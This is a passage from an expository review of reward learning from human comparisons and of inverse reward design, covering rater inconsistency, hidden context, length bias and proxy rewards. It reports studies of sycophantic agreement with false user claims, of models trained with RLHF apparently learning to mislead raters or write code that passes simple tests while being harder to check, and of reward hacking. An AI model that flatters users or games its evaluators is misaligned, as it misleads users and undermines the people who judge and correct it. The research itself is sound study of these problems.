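| One person agrees with their own earlier choice | 68% | 100% |

The Bradley–Terry fit gives A the same lead, log 4 or about 1.39, whether the choices of B are slips or real preferences. More labels reduce the harm done by slips, but they don't help the people who prefer B. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to ask the same person twice.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people repeated comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, which is what we would expect if each choice had a one-in-five chance of being a mistake. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then used only the strong preferences to test reward models. Because the sample is small, the true rate could easily be 10 points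 higher or lower. People may also have changed their minds about the question, which was how an assistant should use what it remembers about them. Still, inconsistency on this scale could produce a lot of disagreement between raters who want the same thing.

Measuring differences of taste also requires many people to judge the same material, which doesn't happen in most datasets. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset in which at least 10 people rated each of 2,582 prompts. The dataset also uses deliberately varied candidate answers, because language models' default answers tend to be so similar that comparing them reveals little about how people differ.

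### One reward for a mixed population

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a reward model learns when it is trained without data on who gave each label. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions they followed or the day of the week.

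Suppose a robot cook serves ten people and learns from their comparisons of three dishes. Each person compares all three pairs and makes no mistakes. The following table, adapted from an example in the paper, shows what each dish is worth to them.

| Dish | Six people | Three people | One person | Average | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Pasta | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 13 |
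| Soup | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Curry has the highest average by far, and it beats each of the other dishes by six votes to four. But the Bradley–Terry fit scores pasta highest, at 1.17 against 1.03 for curry and 0 for soup, because pasta beats soup by nine votes to one. Six people like curry very much, but the labels don't record how strongly they prefer it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when every pair appears equally often and labels are unlimited, the learned reward ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often they beat the others. At the best fit, the model's predicted total wins for each option must equal its actual total. Predicted wins rise with the learned reward, so the option with the most wins gets the highest reward.

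Voters can also gain by lying under Borda count. If the six curry lovers claim to prefer soup to pasta, pasta's wins fall from 13 to 7 and soup's rise from 5 to 11. Curry still has 12, so it comes first.

A different fitting method can't always recover the average from the same labels. Suppose half the raters gain 3 from an option and the other half lose 1, so the average gain is 1. If instead half gain 1 and half lose 3, the average is −1, but the labels split evenly in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues find that the learned ranking does match the averages when the hidden context varies the value of every option independently and by the same distribution. They also warn that the average isn't always the right target, because it can give a lot of power to the few people with the most extreme preferences.

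#### Keeping the groups apart

Giving raters two sets of instructions can have the same effect as using two groups of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset from Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They used a language model to relabel half the data by the opposite criterion, so that a reward model couldn't infer the criterion from the prompt. They tested the resulting reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to give a harmful answer.

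| Training labels | Scores the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, a range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows the proposed remedy, a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. The range is wide when raters using different criteria would disagree, so ranking answers by the bottom of the range penalises those that are helpful by one criterion and harmful by the other. Using the bottom of the range matters, because ranking by the middle gave a higher jailbreak rate (32.1%) than the ordinary reward model did. These were small models from 2023, but the result about Borda count doesn't depend on model size.

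If the data record who gave each label, a developer can instead learn several rewards. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for a chosen number of user groups. The method first learns to represent movements from all users' unlabelled data. It then alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best explains their labels and retraining each model, mostly on labels from its assigned users. Other users' labels get a small weight, which keeps a model with few users from overfitting.

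In simulated walking tasks with few and noisy labels, the resulting group policies scored better on three measures of overall welfare than one policy for everyone or a separate policy for each person. Separate policies do badly because each person supplies too few labels. They would also be expensive to approve, since regulators in the United States, for example, require software validation for powered leg exoskeletons. The users in these experiments labelled single movements as good or bad, but the same grouping would work with comparisons. It would give the six curry lovers and the other four people different cooks, but it would not settle what a single cook should serve all ten.

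### Close calls and hidden differences

Even people with identical tastes can produce misleading labels if they examine some pairs more carefully than others. In Xing's model, mentioned earlier for its account of β, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

log-odds = default + attention × (reward of A − reward of B).

The default is a habit that ignores the options' merits, like the preference for tidy-looking routes, and attention is the value of β for this pair. The reward is the one people would apply after taking in all the relevant information.

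A near-even split can occur because two answers differ little in reward or because people pay little attention to a larger difference. If the answers differ by 0.1 and attention is 1, the log-odds of choosing the better one are 0.1, so people choose it 52.5% of the time. The rate is the same if the answers differ by 2 and attention is 0.05. Which answer a policy learns to give hardly matters in the first case but may matter a lot in the second.

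This affects which questions a learner should ask. Under the ordinary model, a label carries the most information about the size of a gap when people are evenly split, so it makes sense to ask more about such pairs. But an even split may also come from low attention, and Xing shows that the information in a label then grows with the square of attention, so halving attention cuts the information to about a quarter.

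#### How many labels it takes

Suppose a learner knows the size of the gap between two options but not which is better, there is no default, and it may be wrong at most 5% of the time. Write g for attention times the gap. Xing proves that any method needs at least

n = 2 × 0.9² ÷ (g × tanh(g ÷ 2))

labels, where 0.9 is one minus twice the permitted error. For g = 1 this gives 4 labels, and for g = 0.1 it gives 325. These are minimums. A plain majority vote would need 11 labels in the first case and about 1,080 in the second. Most datasets have far fewer labels per pair, so a reward model can get a hidden difference right only if it learns about it from other pairs where people noticed it.

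#### A reversed ranking

More labels don't help if attention varies in certain ways. Xing gives an example with no defaults and three options whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, where ε is a small positive number.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2ε/3 |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8ε/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10ε/3 |

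Most people prefer the better option in every pair. But the log-odds round the loop are ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so they fail the condition for a single score. When log-odds are small and all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit is close to the scores with the smallest squared error. With C fixed at zero, these scores minimise

(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε, so a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3. The learned reward ranks B above A, although A is truly better and most people say so.

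Xing reports that at ε = 0.4 the order stays reversed without the approximation. People then choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The rates in the robot cook example were almost the same: 60% for curry over pasta, 60% for curry over soup and 90% for pasta over soup. Those ten people had different tastes and made no mistakes, whereas here everybody has the same taste and most mistakes come from not looking closely. A learner can't tell from the choice rates alone which explanation is right, and the two need different remedies.

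#### Votes from Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared models left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Xing split the log-odds into a part that a single score for each model can reproduce and a cyclic part that it can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured in squared log-odds. In votes simulated from the best-fitting scores, sampling error alone produced a cyclic part that averaged 2.5% and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

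The result is good evidence that these votes don't exactly follow a single score, but it doesn't show that inattention is the cause. As Xing notes, the data combine many voters and prompts, and a mixture of tastes can also produce cycles. The excess was largest for coding questions, where attention plausibly matters most, but there were too few votes to be confident of that. There was no excess for mathematics. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the overall result to p = 0.06.

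The inconsistency is also small. After allowing for sampling error, using a single score loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, out of a maximum of 1 bit, so a single score describes these average results well. This is weak evidence that it describes individual answers well, because averaging over thousands of prompts could hide large mistakes on a few of them.

#### Recording how long people take

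One way to learn about attention is to record how long each decision takes. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 people made nearly 32,000 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference in closeness was known. People varied sixfold in how strongly their choices responded to the same difference. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but the time taken gave some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

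Labelling software could easily store this information, but it is unclear how well it would reveal hidden mistakes in text. A rater who misses a false claim may take as long as they would to compare two equally good answers, or may quickly choose the more fluent one.

### Length and style

Some biases don't make comparisons inconsistent. Xing observes that if raters give a fixed bonus to a familiar format, the bonus cancels out around every loop of comparisons and becomes part of the score, much as the tidy-route habit became part of the penalty for crossing the rug.

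A policy trained on such scores can learn to collect the bonus. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier model whose reward came from upvotes on the Stack Exchange forums, and which learned to write long answers of lower quality. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Reward models can also learn to score style when raters disagree about substance. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. Recording what each preference was about helped the researchers avoid such conflicts.

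Researchers can estimate the effect of style by adding it to the model:

log-odds = difference in score + c × difference in length.

Researchers fit c, the coefficient of the length term, together with the scores, then leave that term out when ranking answers. The same method works for headings, lists or any other measurable feature.

Length bias is difficult to correct for because length can have real value. Suppose that doubling an answer's length adds 0.5 to the log-odds because raters are impressed by long answers, and another 0.2 because longer answers contain more useful detail. The choices show only the total of 0.7, and a style control removes all of it. Comparing an answer with a padded copy that contains nothing new would isolate the bias. Developers also sometimes ask raters to judge style. Wang and colleagues told raters of computer code to check whether it had enough comments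 and followed established coding style.

The order of the answers seems to matter much less to human raters. In the HelpSteer3 data, the average label was −0.003 on the scale from −3 to +3, so raters hardly favoured either position.

### Agreeing with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of regression in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a mistaken user. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had a language model compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices when the others stayed the same.

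Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of people's choices, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made people more likely to choose a response. The 23 features predicted 71.3% of choices held out from the regression, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. A short list of fairly simple qualities therefore captures most of what the large model could predict from these labels.

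Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people reward agreement with false beliefs. They collected 266 misconceptions and paired an answer that explained the mistake with a persuasive answer that endorsed it. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Since these raters did not hold the beliefs themselves, flattery cannot explain their errors. They had trouble telling good arguments for true claims from good arguments for false ones. A reward model used to train Claude 2, a chatbot released in 2023, scored the false answer above the explained correction in 45% of the hardest cases. When the correction had no explanation, the model scored the false answer higher in 95% of cases across the whole set.

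#### When agreement is right

However, users are often right, and a rater who prefers an answer that agrees with a correct claim is not making a mistake. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues therefore separated valid claims from invalid and doubtful ones in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used a language model to grade over 40,000 examples from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus how often it was less agreeable.

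| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, it won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference comes from claims that deserved agreement. But visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims, while the raters for Community Alignment slightly disfavoured it.

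The datasets differ in prompts, answers and instructions as well as raters, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference. Paid raters in HH-RLHF imagined they were the user, while Chatbot Arena's voters had written the prompts themselves. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of differing values.

A reward model can learn the wrong lesson even from correct labels. If most claims in a dataset are valid, raters will correctly prefer agreement most of the time, and the model may learn to reward agreement whether or not a claim is valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how many valid and invalid claims a dataset contains and giving more weight to those where raters should prefer a correction. They did not test this remedy by training models on the reweighted data.

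One study measured sycophancy in 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using nearly 3,300 messages designed to provoke it. The share of answers that wrongly agreed with the user ranged from 0.2% to 48%. So sycophancy persisted in some models much newer than those of 2023, but it isn't an unavoidable result of training on human feedback. Comparisons also aren't its only source, since placing a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points without further training.

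### Persuasive wrong answers

If raters cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, a policy might earn more approval by becoming more convincing. Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and argued for its choice. The 35 raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests.

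Wen and colleagues compared raters' judgements of models' answers before and after RLHF. Training barely improved the answers' correctness, but raters' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup. On reading questions, with a reward model built for that task, raters' error rate rose from 43% to 58%, which is worse than chance. On programs, it rose from 31% to 46%. According to Wen and colleagues, the models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

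These results are in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They still accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but the original results are now weak evidence of how often that happens. The models also had only 7 billion parameters, so the results would be a poor guide to current systems even without the bugs.

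The error rates before training are probably more reliable, because they don't depend on how the training went. Raters who were paid more for correct judgements still got 41–43% of the reading questions wrong in three minutes. The answers could be found, because the dataset's builders had established them by asking three to five people with no time limit. Giving raters more time is therefore an obvious remedy, although it makes each label more expensive.

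Adding raters helps only if each is right more often than wrong. Suppose all questions are equally hard and raters make mistakes independently. If each rater errs 43% of the time, a majority of five errs 37% of the time. But if each errs 58% of the time, a majority of five errs about 65% of the time.

Expert raters might notice more errors. Wang and colleagues required raters to have relevant degrees for science questions and software experience for code. Their reward models scored about 10 percentage points higher than earlier ones on two benchmarks, but their data also differed in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from expertise. The science specialists agreed with each other almost exactly as much as the general raters did (a kappa of 0.894 against 0.896), but this doesn't show whether expertise helped, because raters who all miss the same error still agree.

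AI assistance could direct people's attention to the parts of an answer that matter. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that language models labelling under human guidance achieved higher agreement than either people or models working alone. For Xing, such help is valuable to the extent that it makes raters attend more closely to pairs that hide an important difference. A good test would use pairs with known errors, including cases where the assistant is wrong, and count how many more errors raters catch with the assistant than without it.

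## Reading a proxy reward as evidence

A proxy reward can be a function that someone writes or a signal that someone measures. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the example of a robot that should lift a cube and hold it up for two seconds. A designer or a language model might write a reward that adds points for reaching, lifting and holding the cube. A measured signal would be the share of attempts in which the robot completes the hold. Other measured signals include the number of tests a program passes and the number of clicks a recommendation attracts.

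A written reward may leave something out or give it the wrong weight. A measured signal may be accurate and still differ from what people care about, by an amount that can depend on the setting. In the same work, two people rated whether robots in video clips had done their task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's own score at 0.78 on a set of robot-arm tasks, but only 0.26 on a set of humanoid robot tasks. Rater error may explain some of the gap, because forward speed is hard to judge from video.

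Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a proxy reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. A robot that instead treats the proxy as the goal trusts every number in it, including those for things the designer never thought about. They call the problem of inferring the true reward from the proxy inverse reward design. Two proxies that produce the same behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind are the same evidence, even if a robot would behave differently under them elsewhere.

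Inverse reward design distinguishes the environment in which the robot acts from the one in which the designer expected it to work. The proxy depends on the expected environment, which other models of proxies leave out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, treats a proxy as approximating the true reward but otherwise unconnected to the environment in which the system acts.

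### How a proxy changes beliefs

The model is the choice formula again, with proxies as the options. Write r for the true reward, p for a proxy, and ψ(p) for what the robot does in the training setting when it maximises p. Then

P(the designer writes p) = exp(β × r(ψ(p))) ÷ the sum of exp(β × r(ψ(p′))) over all proxies p′.

A designer is therefore likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour that is good under the true reward in the training setting. The formula does not account for what the robot would do in any other setting.

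Suppose that the designer of the household robot tests it in a room with a rug and no wet paint, where the route round the rug takes 5 minutes and the route over it takes 3. The designer writes a = 4 for the rug and b = 0 for the paint. If both numbers had to be 0 or 4, there were four proxies to choose from:

| Proxy | Route in the training room | True reward if a = 4 | True reward if a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
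| a = 0, b = 0 | Over the rug | −7 | −3 |
| a = 0, b = 4 | Over the rug | −7 | −3 |
| a = 4, b = 0 | Round the rug | −5 | −5 |
| a = 4, b = 4 | Round the rug | −5 | −5 |

With β = 1, the designer writes the proxy a = 4, b = 0 with probability 0.44 if the true a is 4, and with probability 0.06 if it is 0. Bayes' rule then raises the probability that a = 4 from 0.5 to 0.881. Neither of the designer's probabilities depends on the true value of b, so the probability that b = 4 stays at 0.5, whereas a robot that took the proxy literally would be certain that paint is harmless.

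The proxy gives the learner exactly as much information as one comparison between the two routes. The designer saw the effect of only one of the two numbers, though both look equally definite.

#### The denominator

The sum in the denominator (the normalising constant) measures how well the designer would have done with the other proxies. Without it, a candidate reward that gave high scores to every route would seem to explain any proxy well.

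The answer also depends on which proxies are in the sum. If three quarters of the proxies the designer might have written lead round the rug, even a careless designer would probably have written one of them. Writing one is then less informative, and belief in a = 4 rises only to 0.77.

In realistic problems the sum is very hard to compute. There may be infinitely many possible proxies, and for each one the learner must solve a planning problem to find out what the robot would do. The sum also differs for each candidate true reward, so it does not cancel out of Bayes' rule.

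Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the full sum with a sum over a random sample of proxies. The other replaces proxies with behaviour:

belief in r ∝ prior belief in r × [exp(r(ψ(p))) ÷ the sum of exp(r(ξ)) over all routes ξ]^β.

Here the robot works out what it would do in the training room under the proxy, treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and infers a reward from these imaginary demonstrations. β is larger when the robot trusts the designer more. In the household example, one imaginary trip round the rug gives 0.881 whatever other proxies were available. This figure is correct when the proxies split evenly between the routes, but too high when three quarters of them lead round the rug.

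### Acting on an uncertain reward

A robot that is unsure about paint but averages over its beliefs still drives through to save 3 minutes, as the literal robot would, so uncertainty alone does not make a robot careful.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used worst-case planning. The robot draws a sample of reward functions from its beliefs, scores each path under all of them, and chooses the path whose lowest score is highest. In the example, the lowest score for the path through the paint comes from b = 4, so the robot takes the 3-minute detour.

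When planning, the robot can look for the worst-case reward function once for a whole path or separately for each step. Working step by step was considerably more reliable, probably because a small sample of reward functions may include one that penalises lava and one that penalises another hazard, but none that penalises both.

The scores also need a common zero point, because adding a constant to all the scores under one reward function can change which function is the worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three options, and the best one gave zero to the average behaviour in the training setting.

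### Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tests the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, and the designer did not foresee the lava.

In the two simpler versions, the robot can identify terrain directly. One version gives it an indicator for lava that is never active on the training map, so lava corresponds to the wet paint. The other gives it two sensors whose readings match for every terrain in training. On the test map, lava gives the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other, so a literal robot may head for lava if the proxy relies on the wrong sensor. The inferring robot has no reason to prefer either sensor, and worst-case planning sends it to a target that both sensors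 identify. Clicks resemble one of these sensors if they correlate with satisfaction for familiar recommendations but not for new ones.

The harder versions have no indicator for lava. The robot receives 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer wants to give a reward of 1 to the target, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. The designer either fits a linear function from the 50 numbers to these rewards, using examples of the three known terrains, or trains a classifier to label each square as one of these terrains and attaches the rewards to the labels.

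In all four versions, the inferring robot entered lava in a smaller share of runs than the literal one. The results with rewards fitted to the raw numbers were much like those of the simpler versions, but every method did worse with the classifier. The classifier must give each lava square one of its labels, and if it labels one as a target, the literal robot has a reason to go there. The inferring robot also has a harder problem, because it must use a linear function of the raw numbers to explain behaviour based on the labels.

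These results show that the idea works when its assumptions hold. No human designer took part, and in the simpler versions the experimenters picked the proxy at random. They also chose the planning method after comparing several on the simpler versions, which may make the results look a little better than they are.

### Does the model fit real designers?

The argument for inverse reward design assumes that designers test their rewards and keep those that work, that the learner knows the setting in which they tested, and that the true reward is among the candidates.

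#### Testing, and shared mistakes

Designers do test their reward functions. Knox and colleagues obtained descriptions of the design process behind eight publications on driving, and in all eight cases the researchers had adjusted a linear reward by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward function.

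Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning design a reward for a small game. The agent has to spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Of the participants' final rewards, 83% led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. This fits the assumption behind inverse reward design that a reward may work in some situations and fail in others. But the study doesn't test that assumption directly, because the corners changed at random each time a participant trained an agent, and Booth and colleagues did not check each reward in the layouts its designer had seen.

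The study casts doubt on the assumption that designers' mistakes are random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats these errors as independent, but 83% of the participants set rewards by ranking how good each state is in itself, without thinking about how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative numbers for the rest. The best strategy under this reward is to stand by the water and drink for ever. A learner that took the reward as evidence of the behaviour its designer wanted would infer that the designer wanted an agent that never eats. Collecting rewards from more designers with the same habit would not remove this bias.

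#### Knowing the training setting

The training setting is recorded for a reward that somebody tuned in a simulator, but often not for a measured signal. For example, when a manager chooses clicks as the measure of success, nobody keeps a list of the recommendations the manager had in mind.

A wrong guess about the training setting can be dangerous. Suppose the robot wrongly assumes that its training room also offered a choice between a 3-minute path through wet paint and a 5-minute path around it. With the proxy b = 0, it would have taken the path through the paint, so it infers that the designer approved, and its belief that paint is harmless rises from 0.5 to 0.881. Assuming too narrow a training setting is a safer mistake, since it only leaves the robot more cautious than necessary.

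The setting includes the learning algorithm too, because designers judge a reward by what an agent learns from it. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions for their game by how well agents performed after training on them. When they changed the learning rate, or the weight the agent gives to later rewards, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (0.04 to 0.12). A designer may therefore reject a sound reward because one algorithm learns badly from it, and a learner that assumes perfect planning would misinterpret that choice.

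#### Having the right candidates

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider only linear rewards, which multiply each measured feature by a weight and add the results. They note that if Lavaland described terrain by its colour values, probably no linear reward would come close to the true one.

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) simulated a designer whose true reward included interactions between features, and a learner that considered only candidate rewards without interactions. The learner became confident but performed badly in new environments. A learner that allowed for interactions did much better, even though the designer still answered questions only about linear rewards. The proxy can therefore be simpler than the true reward, as long as the learner considers complicated candidates.

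Good features can also make a linear reward adequate. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) have two language models discuss a task, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, and turn the concerns they raise into measurable features. For pandemic lockdowns, these might include the share of people in critical condition and the severity of the rules. The method then learns the weights from comparisons of imagined outcomes. On lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway driving, its rankings of outcomes matched the true reward's much more closely than those of reward functions that a language model wrote directly. This method isn't inverse reward design, and programs supplied the preferences, but a similar discussion might identify lava as a relevant feature before a robot encounters it.

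#### Unfamiliar things can be good

Even if all three assumptions hold, worst-case planning makes a robot avoid everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a pot of gold as carefully as lava. If the household robot came across a mat that might either dirty its wheels or clean them, it would go around the mat every time and never learn which the mat does.

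This is because a proxy tested only in a room without a mat leaves the mat's value unidentified, and a better algorithm can't extract that value from the proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the method to be used mainly to find out what to ask the designer next, and most of the later work has gone in this direction.

### Getting more evidence from the designer

#### One proxy for each environment

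Designers usually look for a single reward that works in all their training environments, but a change that improves behavior in one often worsens it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. The learner treats each one as evidence about the same true reward and multiplies the probabilities. For the household robot, a proxy for a room with a rug and another for a room with paint would raise the probabilities of a = 4 and b = 4 to 0.881 each.

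They tested this with 30 people on grid navigation and 60 people on a robot arm that had to move past a person and a vase. Participants adjusted the weights with sliders, either for each environment separately or for all at once. Averaged over the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret (lost true reward) in new environments. Its ease-of-use ratings were 84.6% higher.

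Some of this advantage might have come from the inference rather than from dividing up the work, so Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the single joint reward. This reduced its regret, but separate design still did significantly better.

Further studies showed when separate design helps. With five relevant features, it was better when each environment contained three or four of them. There was little difference when each contained only two, which makes the trade-offs trivial, or all five, which makes each environment as hard as the whole problem. Separate design clearly saved time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

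Designers took longer to write rewards for environments in which few reward functions produce the right behaviour, but those rewards worked better in other environments. An environment is easy to design for when many different rewards produce the right behaviour, so the designer's choice there is weak evidence about which of them is true.

These results are limited because Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the robot should take, whereas real designers have to decide that for themselves. The method also assumes that the designer writes each proxy independently. If someone writes a = 4 for five similar rooms, the learner multiplies its odds by 7.4 five times and ends at about 22,000 to one. But if they copied the number from the first room to the other four, the odds should be only 7.4 to one.

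#### Questions about rewards

A proxy that the designer picks freely shows which behaviour is best in the training environment, but not how the other options compare. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose software books flights. She adjusts its reward until the software picks a $7 non-stop daytime flight, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The software later books an overnight flight because it is cheap.

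Their method asks Alice to choose from a small set of reward functions that leaves out the best ones. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the second, which shows that she will pay $2 more to avoid flying overnight. The denominator also takes little computation, because a small set gives it only a few terms.

In simulations with flights and grid navigation, the learner learned more from large sets at first. But after as few as five questions, small sets led to better behaviour in new environments than repeatedly asking for the best reward overall. Questions chosen for their expected information worked better than random ones. All the answers came from simulated designers who followed the model that the learner assumed, so it remains unclear how accurately people would answer. Alice could answer because the training data contained overnight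 flights, but Mindermann and colleagues note that their method can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, such as lava.

#### Proposing new environments

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, address this limitation by having the robot choose the environment. The robot uses its current beliefs to find the environment where it would learn most from a new proxy, then asks the designer to write a reward that works there. The household robot would choose a room with wet paint, where b = 0 and b = 4 lead to different paths.

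They tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the method reduced regret faster than choosing environments at random or picking the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. On one nearly empty road, the current reward made the car crash into one of only two other vehicles.

Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's university then designed rewards over four rounds. The rewards they wrote for the proposed environments led to the fewest violations of seven rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The experts also rated the car's behaviour as worse in these environments than in the most crowded ones, so the method found real weaknesses. Several of these, such as near misses, broke none of the seven rules, so a search for violations would have missed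 them.

The robot can only propose environments that its simulator can produce, so whoever built the simulator must have thought of wet paint, although they need not have thought about how bad it is to drive through it. This requires less foresight, but it doesn't cover hazards that nobody imagined.

### Large models

No published work seems to apply inverse reward design to a large language model. One likely reason is the amount of computation required. The method depends on what the system would do under many proxies, and with reinforcement learning, finding this out takes a separate training run for each. Booth and colleagues needed 3 to 11 minutes to train one neural-network agent on their tiny game. At that rate, a thousand proxies would take 50 to 180 hours, and language models take vastly more computation to train.

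Automated reward design already does some of the computation this requires. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a round in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for pressing a button. A program trained a policy on each and kept the reward that led to the most successful policy, which pressed the button in 89% of attempts. The worst policy never pressed it. All the options and the behaviour they produce are known, so the denominator would have only eight terms. But if a benchmark score makes the selection, the inference can recover only what the benchmark measures. Learning what a person wants would require a person to choose among the policies, which some of these systems allow.

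For language models, researchers have instead built reward models that output an uncertainty estimate. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a network that predicts a mean and a spread for each answer's reward. The spread is meant to be wide when labels conflict or an answer is unlike the training data, and using it when training the language model reduced reward hacking.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious score from such a range of rewards:

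cautious score = −κ × log(average of exp(−r ÷ κ)).

A smaller κ means more caution. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −2. The plain average is 1.2, and the cautious score approaches it as κ grows. At κ = 1 the cautious score is −0.46, and as κ approaches zero it approaches −2, the lowest of the ten scores. So κ sets a scale that runs from worst-case planning over a sample of rewards to averaging over them.

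This covers the planning half of inverse reward design, but the uncertainty has a different source. Inverse reward design infers from the training setting that b could be 0 or 4, whereas ten reward models trained on the same comparisons reveal uncertainty only where they happen to disagree. Hahami and colleagues note that such models can share the same failures. If all ten have learned to score long answers too highly, they will agree on those answers and show little uncertainty about them.

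## What happens when a proxy reward is optimised

A proxy reward can agree closely with the true reward on all the behaviour its designer has seen and still produce bad behaviour, because training searches for whatever scores highest, including behaviour nobody has seen. Researchers call this reward hacking. They define it in two main ways, and some proxies are safe under one definition but not the other.

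### Two definitions of reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if there are two policies where switching from one to the other would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward. The proxy counts as hackable if training could make that switch, even if it never does.

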